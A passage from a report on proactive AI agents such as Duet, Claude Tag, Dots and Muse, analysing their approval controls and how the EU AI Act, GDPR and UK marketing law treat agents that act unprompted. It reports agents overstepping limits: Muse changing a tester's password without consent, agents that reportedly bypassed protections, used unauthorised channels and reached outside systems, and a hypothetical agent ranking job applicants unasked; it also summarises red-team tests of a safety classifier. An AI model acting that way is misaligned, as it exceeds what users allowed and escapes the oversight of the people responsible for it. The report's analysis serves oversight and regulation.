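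Dots do somewhat better than Duet on two of the other controls. They are off by default for organisations on the Enterprise plan, so an administrator has to allow them. Resetting a dot also deletes its scheduled tasks, which is close to a stop that cancels future wake-ups, although it erases the dot's conversations and memories too. As with Duet, app permissions carry over from the company's other products. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* adds that users can see whether work is in progress, scheduled or completed, and that work towards a goal uses up the plan's allowance but conversation does not.

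### What a list of approvals leaves out

Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Mynavi News, and it also runs on a virtual machine in the cloud. If so, the 03:00 email would stop at the same point as in Duet.

But a list of actions that need approval protects only against the actions on it. Before the launch, Muse changed a tester's password without consent, according to Clubic's *Claude Duet, l’agent IA d’Anthropic qui prépare vos journées de travail*. Changing a password is neither sending an email nor making a purchase, and it isn't among the four actions in Duet's launch terms either, so Duet would depend on its automated check to catch it. Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet* is more sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that Meta promised to prevent unauthorised access to personal information and broke that promise, and asking why Anthropic's assurances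 should fare better. One incident before release does not show how often Muse oversteps now, but it shows that a developer's list can miss an action most users would want to approve.

### Joining a conversation uninvited

Anthropic's Claude Tag works inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. Channel members can call it by typing its name, but it also reads the channel and can start work without being called. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes a case in which one engineer has a theory about a bug and another has the evidence for it. Neither asks for help, but Claude Tag connects their messages, opens a thread and starts investigating.

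Any member of the channel can switch off "Respond automatically", after which Claude Tag speaks only when someone tags it. This is the clearest permission to start in any of these products, because switching it off stops unprompted work without affecting work on request. It is also unusual because people who didn't install the agent can use it. Members can instead write the instruction "Never respond here unless someone tags you", but then the limit depends on the model following it, as with GAIA's prompt.

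In August 2026, Anthropic moved the decision about when Claude Tag acts from a separate component into the agent itself. Previously, a small classifier looked at each new message and decided yes or no. Now the main model reads the wider conversation and chooses whether to reply, start deeper work, add the message to existing work or stay silent. The change may well have improved the product. Anthropic reports that it made Claude roughly 30% better at judging when to respond, but did not explain in the announcement how it calculated the figure.

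### Who can change these controls

Users can change only the settings they are given, and the developer controls everything else, including which settings exist. Anthropic has said that it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval. It made a similar change in Claude Code, where the automated classifier became the default reviewer for new sessions on three plans from 14 August. Customers on its Enterprise plan and several cloud platforms had more time to evaluate the change. The published terms would not prevent OpenAI from letting proactive research send messages, or Anthropic from checking accounts every ten minutes. Link's separate approval step is a partial exception, because it belongs to another company and Anthropic cannot remove it alone.

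Outsiders also have little way to check the limits that software is supposed to enforce. Anthropic says its own teams tried to make Duet leak information or act without approval, and that an external security firm examined the service with access to the source code. Help Net Security reports no results from either exercise. The closest published figures are for the classifier in Claude Code. The safety company Apollo Research worked with Anthropic on simulated attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. An independent evaluation by Trajectory Labs found that none of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded. These tests cover deliberate attacks on a coding agent. Independent tests of how Duet, dots or Muse handle mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the 5% discount, appear to be lacking.

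The developers present the controls as their own choices. Anthropic says Duet follows its "framework for trustworthy agents", a company document. OpenAI describes its own combination of isolated workspaces, automatic review, agent identity and monitoring for persistent agents. None of the launch reports quotes Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta saying that a law or standard required an approval gate, a cap or a read-only mode. Companies have little reason to discuss legal duties in a product launch, so a law may still apply.

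Duet is open only to US subscribers, and OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the release of dots to individual Pro users. The launch coverage included no legal explanation for either restriction. The exclusion of individual European subscribers from dots was evidently not due to a general ban on agents that start work themselves, since OpenAI offers dots to Business Premium customers in every region where ChatGPT is available.

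## The EU AI Act

In the launch coverage of Duet, dots and Muse, no company said a law required its controls. The law most likely to require them is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It covers AI systems that are sold in the EU or whose output is used there, even if the developer is elsewhere. The Act follows the approach of product safety law. The provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, must build certain safeguards into it, and the deployer, who uses it under their own authority, must operate it properly.

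Much of the Act does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed the most demanding rules. The rules for AI systems with listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect earlier.

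### Does the definition require a prompt?

The Act has no separate category for agents, so it covers an agent only if the agent meets the general definition of an AI system. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system runs on machines, is meant to work with "varying levels of autonomy", and infers from its input how to produce outputs that serve "explicit or implicit objectives". Those outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual environments.

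A system can receive input under the Act even if nobody prompts it. The definition doesn't require input to come from a person, and the Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system. At 03:00 the invoice agent receives a standing prompt from its own software and then opens the mailbox itself, so it has input of both kinds. The definition also includes implicit objectives, which covers an instruction as loose as "keep the paperwork in order".

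The Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" doesn't address whether an agent acts without being prompted. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read it as a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps alone. Adding a heartbeat, which lets an agent start without a prompt, doesn't move it along that range. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the phrase. They argue that agents differ from other AI in structure, because an agent repeats a loop of reasoning, acting and observing, and that no scale of levels captures this. They are right about the loop, but prompted agents run it too, so it doesn't distinguish them from agents that act unprompted.

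The definition therefore covers an unprompted agent on the same terms as a prompted one. The Commission's non-binding guidelines divide the definition into seven elements, which Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists on its website. They include autonomy, adaptiveness and inference, but not who or what starts a run.

The definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. The owner of the small firm is a deployer, but a hobbyist running OpenClaw on a home server is not, and the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun may not have been one either.

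### The invoice and the job applicants

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk.

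According to Nannini and colleagues, the Act's requirements for an agent depend on the domain it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. In their table of common agents, the two versions of the worked example fall under different rules. An accounting agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is not high-risk unless it assesses creditworthiness. A recruitment agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk, so the Act's whole chapter on high-risk systems applies to it.

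The 03:00 email, which reaches an outsider and gives away money, falls outside the strict rules, while a ranking that never leaves the firm's computer falls inside them. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people's rights, since someone can lose a job over a wrong ranking. But the boundary is less firm than it looks. If the invoice agent considers whether the customer is likely to pay before it decides how much to offer, it may be getting close to assessing an individual's creditworthiness, which is on the list, because the customer is a sole trader and so counts as an individual.

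Whether an agent is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore sets this purpose in writing before the agent first runs. It also usually decides for itself whether the purpose is high-risk, since the Act requires no regulator's approval before sale. Classification can be hard even for ordinary systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be conclusively classified, although the study predates the Act's final text.

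### Who chose to rank the applicants?

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent's classification can change with its job. Its example is a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. In the variant of the invoice example, nobody asks the agent to take on a different job. The provider sold an assistant for office paperwork, the owner told it to keep the paperwork in order, and the agent picked the folder.

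The purpose could still be attributed to the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines, published by the Commission on 19 May 2026, under which a general-purpose AI system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An agent advertised as able to deal with any office document would then have been high-risk from the day it went on sale, and the night-time ranking would not change its status. A practical advantage of this approach is that it doesn't matter who started the run.

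The owner is the other candidate. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, which would be very heavy for a small firm. But it is doubtful that she modified anything. She wrote a broad instruction and left a folder the agent could access, but made no decision about recruitment. If she finds the ranking in the morning and uses it to choose whom to interview, the case against her becomes much stronger.

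The purpose may also not be attributable to anyone, because Article 25 covers distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and an agent is none of these. If the provider had excluded recruitment in every document and the owner never asked for it, one could reasonably argue that the system was not high-risk when it ranked the applicants. Neither the provider nor the owner would then have owed the applicants any of the high-risk duties. If an authority later decided that the owner had become the provider, she might get little help from the original provider. It must normally hand over documentation and explain known failures, but not if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

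The Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" doesn't resolve this. It covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. An agent that opens a folder without being prompted fits neither description well. The concept also matters mainly for how providers of high-risk systems assess risks, and it does not make an ordinary system high-risk.

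Osmond and Jego call the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw", because agents generate their own steps and the developer can foresee none of them. This is overstated, since a developer who cannot predict a particular run can still easily predict that an agent with access to job applications might sort them. They also say that the distinction between provider and deployer collapses when a business takes a freely available model, wraps it in an agent loop and connects it to a live database. The Act seems to cover this case, because a business that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. Their criticism is stronger in the case of the job applicants, because the intended purpose under the Act comes from the provider's documents, while the agent took its purpose from what it found in a folder.

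### What the Act requires of a high-risk agent

Assuming the ranking agent is high-risk and the December 2027 rules already apply, several articles could be relevant to its unprompted runs.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life. The provider could address the extra risk from frequent heartbeats by capping the number of runs, improving the model or adding an approval gate, and any of these could comply. Because Article 9 leaves the choice of measure to the provider, it could be read broadly enough to cover all eight proactive-operation controls without requiring any of them. The grades below therefore count a control as covered only if an agent without it would probably breach a more specific duty.

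Article 12 comes closer to requiring one of the controls, a record of what triggered the agent. High-risk systems must automatically record events over their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in use. The trigger seems to qualify as such an event. Recording it would help a firm choose the right remedy, since a faulty ranking started by a stranger's email needs a different one from a faulty ranking started by a timer.

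Article 12(3) adds a more precise rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. Their logs must record the date and time at which each use starts and ends. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a log of starts, but the rule doesn't require the logs to record what started each use. It would also be awkward to apply to a heartbeat agent, because each of the 48 daily wake-ups might be a separate use, or the agent might be in a single use that began when the owner installed it. In the second case, the log would contain only one start time, which would hardly help an investigator.

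Current logging practice may not fill the gap. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says that logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs miss failures in how people delegate work and oversee it. The list has no separate entry for the trigger, and neither did Ge's ideal log for OpenClaw, though an investigator could sometimes infer the trigger from the recorded input.

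The most useful provisions for unprompted runs are on human oversight. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. This duty covers a high-risk agent running at 03:00. The provider has to make oversight possible but doesn't have to keep someone on duty overnight. Holding every important output for human review in the morning would probably be enough.

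Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. If autonomy were the only factor, an agent that drafts work and waits for approval would need little oversight, however often it starts without a prompt. Because risks and context also count, a provider or regulator could treat unprompted work as a reason for closer oversight.

Article 14 then lists what the person in charge must be able to do, and three items matter here:

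- She must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system. If she can't stop it working unasked without also giving up its work on request, she arguably lacks that power. This amounts to a veto, so the agent may start unless she objects.
- She must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Nobody can reverse a rejection email that an applicant has already read, so for acts of that kind she needs to see the output first. That comes close to requiring an approval gate.
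- She must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". If the agent wakes again at the next heartbeat, it has hardly halted. A provider could reply that "interrupt" refers only to the current run.

The article explicitly requires human approval before action in only one case. After a remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

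Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that stopping works for agents at all. An automatic kill switch works only if someone anticipated the events that should trigger it, and an agent's actions can be reversed only if there is a safe earlier state to return to, which isn't the case once an email has been sent. These problems limit the repair of harm, but they don't apply to cancelling future wake-ups, which Claude Code already allows.

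Gardhouse and colleagues write that Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They conclude that providers must design oversight measures but that deployers don't have to implement them. A court could well disagree, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures.

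Even on that reading, the owner's duties depend on the provider's instructions. If the instructions tell her to switch off the heartbeat outside working hours, she must. If they don't mention the heartbeat, Article 26 adds only a general duty to watch for danger, which is hard to do for runs she doesn't know about.

### Telling the customer and the applicants

The invoice agent is not high-risk, so nothing in the previous section applies to it. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities still apply, however a run starts, but offering a 5% discount is far from violating either. That leaves the transparency rules in Article 50. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, these apply to an agent intended to interact with people or to generate content. The provider must design such an agent so that people know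 they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

The sole trader should therefore learn that software wrote to him. But the duty depends on what the provider intended, and the provider of an agent sold to sort a mailbox could say it was never meant to deal with outsiders. If the owner approves each draft, as she would in Duet, the provider might also argue that she is the one interacting with the sole trader, so her approval could remove the notice. Even if he were notified that AI wrote the email, he would not learn from the notice that nobody at the firm had decided on the discount, which he might want to know before relying on it.

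The Act would leave the applicants better off, at least on paper. If the system is high-risk, the deployer must tell people when it uses the system to make or support decisions about them, and must explain the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. The applicants at the bottom of the list would then learn that they had been ranked. But the firm can only tell them about a ranking it knows of. The agent produced this one without being asked and saved it in a folder, and no article expressly requires the agent to report its overnight work to its owner.

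### The eight grades

| Control | High-risk agent | Invoice agent | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | By extension | Absent | Power not to use the system in a particular situation (Article 14) |
| Limits on triggers | Absent | Absent | No rule on which timers or events may start a run, or who may create them |
| Caps | Absent | Absent | No rule on the number, hours or cost of runs |
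| Tiers of action | By extension | Absent | Power to disregard, override or reverse outputs (Article 14) |
| Expiry | Absent | Absent | No end date for a user's permission |
| Log of starts | By extension | Absent | Automatic recording of events (Article 12) |
| Notice | By extension | By extension | Disclosure to people who deal with AI (Article 50) or face its decisions (Article 26) |
| A stop that cancels future wake-ups | By extension | Absent | Stop button and halt in a safe state (Article 14) |

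The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require any of the controls. The three that are absent even for a high-risk agent all concern what happens between runs: who sets the next wake-up, how many wake-ups there can be and how long the owner's permission lasts. A law modelled on product safety could easily miss these because it covers a system's features when it goes on sale, not a permission that the owner later gives and forgets.

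### Rules for the models underneath

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which most agents run. The Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market or society. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it requires developers to consider four risks in every case, including loss of control. Developers must test both how a model answers single requests and how it behaves as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over time. The code also treats a model's capacity to evade human oversight as a source of risk.

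The code has little effect on the 03:00 email because it is aimed at disasters, not at harms like an unwanted discount. It mentions possible safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but lets the developer decide which are appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues found no discussion in it of emergency stops or oversight protocols for agents. The duties also fall on the model's developer, who has no control over the heartbeat in OpenClaw.

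With Duet, dots and Muse, the same company makes the model and sets the timer. In such cases, the Commission's AI Office takes over enforcement from national authorities, so a single regulator could examine the model and the timer together. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories of the code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta has refused to sign.

### Do agents need new law?

Whether the Act deals adequately with agents in general is disputed. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, summarise the longer paper they wrote with Kolt. They argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice on five challenges:

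- On performance, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which presupposes a right answer. Many of an agent's tasks have none, and whether to offer a late payer 5% may be one of them. The requirement of robustness fits better, but the Act focuses on technical backups and neglects failures such as objectives that gradually shift.
- On misuse, only developers of models have to address it. Agent providers have general cybersecurity duties, and the attacks that the Act names do not include instructions hidden in an email or web page.
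- On privacy, the Act presupposes a finite set of data that the provider can protect before launch, whereas an agent keeps collecting data from contexts that people would normally keep apart.
- On equity, the main tool for fair decisions is an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, and private employers don't have to carry one out. The firm that ranked the applicants would be exempt.
- On oversight, the Act presupposes that people can follow what an agent does and can halt or reverse it, which may be impossible for an agent that acts very fast in the outside world.

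They add that Article 14 treats oversight as a matter of human attention and neglects technical controls such as automated logging. That criticism is fair to Article 14 read alone but less fair to the Act as a whole, because Article 12 requires automated logs. They also cite the attack on Scott Shambaugh as the independent work of an agent that "went rogue", but the surviving evidence cannot establish that the agent acted independently.

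Nannini and colleagues are much more confident in the same text. They think an agent "satisfies every element" of the definition, and that the legislature deliberately left agents unnamed so that the Act would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such an inventory might have identified the folder of applications before the small firm's agent found it, but it wouldn't necessarily list the timers and events that can start a run.

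Both groups accept that the Act applies, so their disagreement over the law is fairly narrow and concerns agents that cannot meet a requirement. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. On that view, the rule works as intended, and the provider must either fix the agent or keep it off the market. Gardhouse and colleagues see the fact that agents may be technically unable to meet a requirement as a sign that the rule suits agents badly, and they want policymakers to change their approach.

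Nannini and colleagues' reading fits the text better, because product safety law ordinarily keeps unsafe products off the market even when nobody knows how to make them safe. But their argument applies only to high-risk agents. The invoice agent is not high-risk, so it can drift any amount without breaching the high-risk requirements, and the same is true of most agents that send emails and tidy files.

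The two groups largely agree on practice. Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. In May, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, reported that the Commission had since updated its answer to a frequently asked question. The updated answer confirms that the existing definitions cover agents, but presents the Commission's views as "only preliminary". It describes agents as able to take in information from their environment and act on it, but doesn't discuss what starts them.

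Neither group treats an unprompted start as a separate problem. Nannini and colleagues come closest in a footnote, where they say that a system changing its goals or intended domain of use without outside control belongs to "the domain of science fiction". The example of the job applicants shows how a modest version could happen with ordinary software. The firm's accounts assistant could become a recruitment tool for a night by taking a broad instruction literally, without rewriting its goals.

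### The missing standard on oversight

The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. A provider that follows a standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish by the end of 2026 and had agreed to let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote. The delay to the standards was a key reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

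Nannini and colleagues expect the standards to address agents. They base this expectation on public statements and on what the Act would require, because the drafts are confidential. The Future Society, a policy organisation, had predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati, who both work there, now ask the Commission to make sure the drafters address agents explicitly, starting with how to meet the human oversight duties when an agent works autonomously.

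The standard could bring unprompted starts within the Act without new legislation by treating each one as a separate use of the system. Article 14 would then require the provider to let the overseer refuse each start, and the logs under Article 12 could record it as an event with its own cause. This would still leave out the invoice agent, because no high-risk standard covers it.

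## Data protection and unsolicited-message law in the EU and the UK

The AI Act imposes almost no obligations on the invoice agent because the agent is not high-risk. Data protection law has no such threshold. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly any automated use of information about an identifiable living person, so it applies to the sole trader's unpaid bill as well as to the job applications. The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and Parliament amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The 03:00 email may also fall under separate rules on electronic marketing, which restrict messages that the recipient did not ask for, whether or not the agent's owner requested them.

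### Who answers for a run that nobody requested?

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, which is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. Processing includes consulting the data. Neither definition requires a person to give a command at the time, so the firm is processing the sole trader's data at 03:00 just as it would be if the owner had opened his file herself.

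The job applicants are a harder case because nobody at the firm decided to rank them. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), rejects the kind of argument the owner might make, that nobody determined the purpose of the ranking. Its *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for what they do with personal information. A firm may not fully control an agent's behaviour, but it still controls whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept. That seems right here, since the owner held the applications in order to choose staff and left them where the agent could read them.

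The vendor may also be a controller. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that some developers accept the role only for development, maintenance and security, and leave the rest to their customers. The ICO says that organisations should interpret the concept of a controller broadly, and that whoever sets protocols, permissions and access controls may take on a controller's responsibilities. A company that sets how often its agent checks a customer's accounts, as Anthropic does with Duet, is arguably making such a decision.

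A controller also needs a lawful basis for each use of the data. According to Legal 500, the ICO does not accept that a user's instruction, or the contract between user and provider, supplies one for everything the agent then does. An instruction such as "Keep the paperwork in order" is therefore not enough. The firm would probably rely on its legitimate interests and have to weigh its interest in being paid against the interests of the people whose data the agent reads. It could easily justify reading an invoice on this basis, but would find it much harder to justify reading the private messages the agent opens while looking for that invoice.

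The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so most hobbyists running OpenClaw at home have no obligations under it. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption does not cover publishing information about other people on the open internet. If the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun had been based in the EU, the exemption would probably not have covered the post about Scott Shambaugh.

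### Reading a mailbox in case something matters

Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. The controller must decide on those purposes by the time it collects the data. An agent that opens a mailbox every few hours to see whether anything matters reads each message before it has determined the purpose of reading it.

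Suppose a customer emailed the firm in March to place an order. The firm collected his message to deal with that order, which plainly includes chasing the bill. The owner then let an assistant search the mailbox on request, and a background agent was later given the same access, as Duet would be. The customer's data is now put to a third use, monitoring, and no one had to write down what the monitoring was for.

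The ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and must have a justifiable reason for the access. It also warns against setting a purpose so broad that it covers anything the agent might do. "In case something matters" seems both too weak a reason for access and too broad a purpose.

The owner can reasonably reply that a secretary who opens the post each morning also reads everything to find out what needs attention, and nobody thinks this breaches the GDPR. "Handling the firm's correspondence" is a real purpose, and it would probably cover an agent that reads each new email once. It is a weaker justification for searching years of old folders or keeping notes on what correspondents say about their health. *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, notes that an agent's memory of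 one task may help with another even if that second use is not compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected.

A written checklist helps a good deal because it lets the owner specify a purpose in advance. For example, she can write in HEARTBEAT.md that her OpenClaw agent should look for invoices more than 30 days late. If the file is missing, the model decides what to do without a purpose she has specified.

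Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, also limits how much processing a controller may do. By default, a controller may process only the data that each purpose requires, and this limit covers "the extent of their processing". That extent arguably includes how often an agent rereads the same messages. An agent that checks once a day will find an overdue invoice within 24 hours of its falling overdue. If the agent has a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the other 47 each day need some other justification. No regulator appears to have applied Article 25 to a heartbeat, but the wording is broad enough to allow it.

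Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment must describe the planned operations and their purposes. When an agent sets its own goal, the owner can't describe these precisely, but she can still list the folders the agent can open, and a folder of job applications would stand out. An assessment can also go out of date. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that an update which reaches a new data source or reduces human oversight can change the legal analysis even if the product's overall purpose stays the same. When the vendor controls the updates, the owner may learn of the change only after it has taken effect.

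### Ranking applicants without a person

Purpose limitation gives the job applicants little protection, because they sent in their details so that the firm could compare applicants, and the agent used the details for that purpose. The rules on automated decisions are more useful to them, but EU and UK law now differ on these rules.

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this is a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what the article is meant to cover.

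Whether the agent acted lawfully at 03:00 depends largely on how the owner uses its ranking at nine. She could argue that the agent only made a list and that she chose whom to interview, but in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if she interviews the top five and never opens the other applications, the ranking decided the outcome for everyone below fifth place. If she reads every application and uses the list only to order her reading, the ranking did not decide the outcome. If she never finds the file, no decision has been made.

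The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* describes the change as relaxing some restrictions. For most data, a firm may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Such decisions are still banned, with narrow exceptions, when they use special category data, such as health, ethnicity or trade union membership.

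CVs often contain such data, and the ICO warns that agents pursuing open-ended goals may infer it in unexpected ways. If an agent guesses from a two-year gap in employment that an applicant has been ill, and marks her down for it, the firm could become subject to the strict rule instead of the lenient one without the owner noticing.

The ICO also sets a fairly high standard for human involvement. According to Legal 500, the ICO expects organisations to look at the whole workflow and does not assume that one human step in a chain of machine decisions is meaningful. The reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system. A reviewer who only glances at the top of a list of applicants would not meet that standard for those at the bottom.

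None of this applies to the discount, because five per cent off one bill is not a significant effect. Under the rules on automated decisions, the agent could therefore send the email without anyone's approval.

### Is the 03:00 email marketing?

Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids direct marketing by email to individuals who have not consented beforehand. The UK counterpart is regulation 22 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR). Both contain an exception for existing customers. A firm that obtained an address while making a sale may email the customer about its own similar products if it offered a simple way to refuse when it collected the address and does so again in every message.

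The consent rule protects the customer because he is a sole trader, whom UK law counts as an individual. It would not protect a limited company that received the same email, and the Directive leaves the protection of companies to each member state. The rule applies even though the agent acted unprompted. Regulation 22 binds anyone who transmits the message or instigates its transmission, and an owner who connected an agent to her outgoing mail would struggle to show that she did neither.

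A plain payment reminder advertises nothing, so it is not direct marketing, which UK law defines as advertising or marketing material directed to particular individuals. The ICO has long treated messages that tell customers something they need to know about an existing purchase as service messages, which fall outside the direct marketing rules. The firm may therefore email the sole trader a reminder without being asked, and these rules don't limit the time of day or the number of reminders.

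Whether the discount changes the answer depends on what it applies to. If the agent offers 5% off the overdue bill for payment this week, the firm is reducing a debt and selling nothing new, so the email is probably still a service message. The contrary argument relies on *StWL* (2021), in which the Court of Justice asked whether a message pursues a commercial purpose and reaches the consumer individually. But every payment reminder is meant to bring in money, so that reading would eliminate the distinction between marketing and service messages.

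If the agent instead offers 5% off the next order, the marketing rules apply because the email promotes a sale, even though its main purpose is to collect a debt. Large companies have misclassified marketing emails even with people in charge. In 2021 the ICO fined American Express £90,000 for more than four million marketing emails, many of which the company had regarded as account servicing. An agent that writes each email afresh could include marketing one night and not the next, so checking a sample of its messages would give the owner only limited assurance.

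The exception for existing customers could still make the second version lawful, but only if the email tells the sole trader how to refuse further marketing. An agent writing the email on its own may well leave that out, so the firm can have its software add the instructions to every outgoing message. The firm also needs a list of people who have objected, which the sending tool checks before each message, because the GDPR gives everyone an absolute right to object to direct marketing.

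If the owner had agreed a later payment date by telephone, the sole trader has a better complaint under the accuracy principle. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and the agent's record of him as a late payer fits that definition. The ICO reports concerns that a mistake in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. He can have the record corrected, but only after he has received the email.

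PECR has a stricter rule for automated telephone calls. Regulation 19, which dates from 2003, covers systems capable of "automatically initiating a sequence of calls" according to stored instructions and of transmitting sounds other than live speech. This plainly describes a machine that starts an action by itself. Such a system may make marketing calls only to people who have consented to them, with no exception for existing customers. The drafters had recorded messages in mind, but an agent that telephones customers in a synthetic voice seems to fit the description. The rule has not stopped automated nuisance calls, and the ICO reported in October 2026 that complaints about them had almost tripled in three months.

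### What the UK regulator has done so far

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, about recent testing and deployment of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels to communicate and accessed outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The ICO asked several developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place at the time. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

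The ICO described these questions as ongoing, and *AI agents* (Neely, 2026), a governance adviser's commentary published the same day, stresses that nobody has been found in breach. According to the announcement, the ICO had taken a more serious step with X.AI by opening a formal investigation into its Grok system, and had then paused routine engagement with the company. The reported incidents seem to involve mainly agents that went beyond a test someone had started, so any findings may concern agents exceeding their scope more than agents starting work unasked.

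In the announcement, the ICO acknowledged that current practices for training foundation models, the large models underneath most AI products, present technical challenges for compliance, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. The admission concerns how companies train models on personal data, and the ICO did not extend it to agents. Neely takes it as a sign that existing law may not work well enough for agents, which may be true but goes beyond what the ICO said.

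The ICO went further on agents six weeks later. In the post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), one of its executive directors, accepts that consumer agents raise "some novel questions" about how the law applies. One arises because an agent's access permissions can change as it works. Another is whether people can be said to understand what they authorise if nobody has told them about the risks.

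The October announcement also opened a six-week call for evidence, with 45 questions on security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful basis. Under its definition, quoted in National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), an agent's goals may include "intermediate, self-defined objectives" that serve an overarching goal. Chasing an invoice to keep the paperwork in order would be one such objective. According to Legal 500, the ICO recognises that agents take intermediate steps no user asked for, and it does not accept an agent's discovery of a new use for personal data as proof that the use is compatible with the original purpose.

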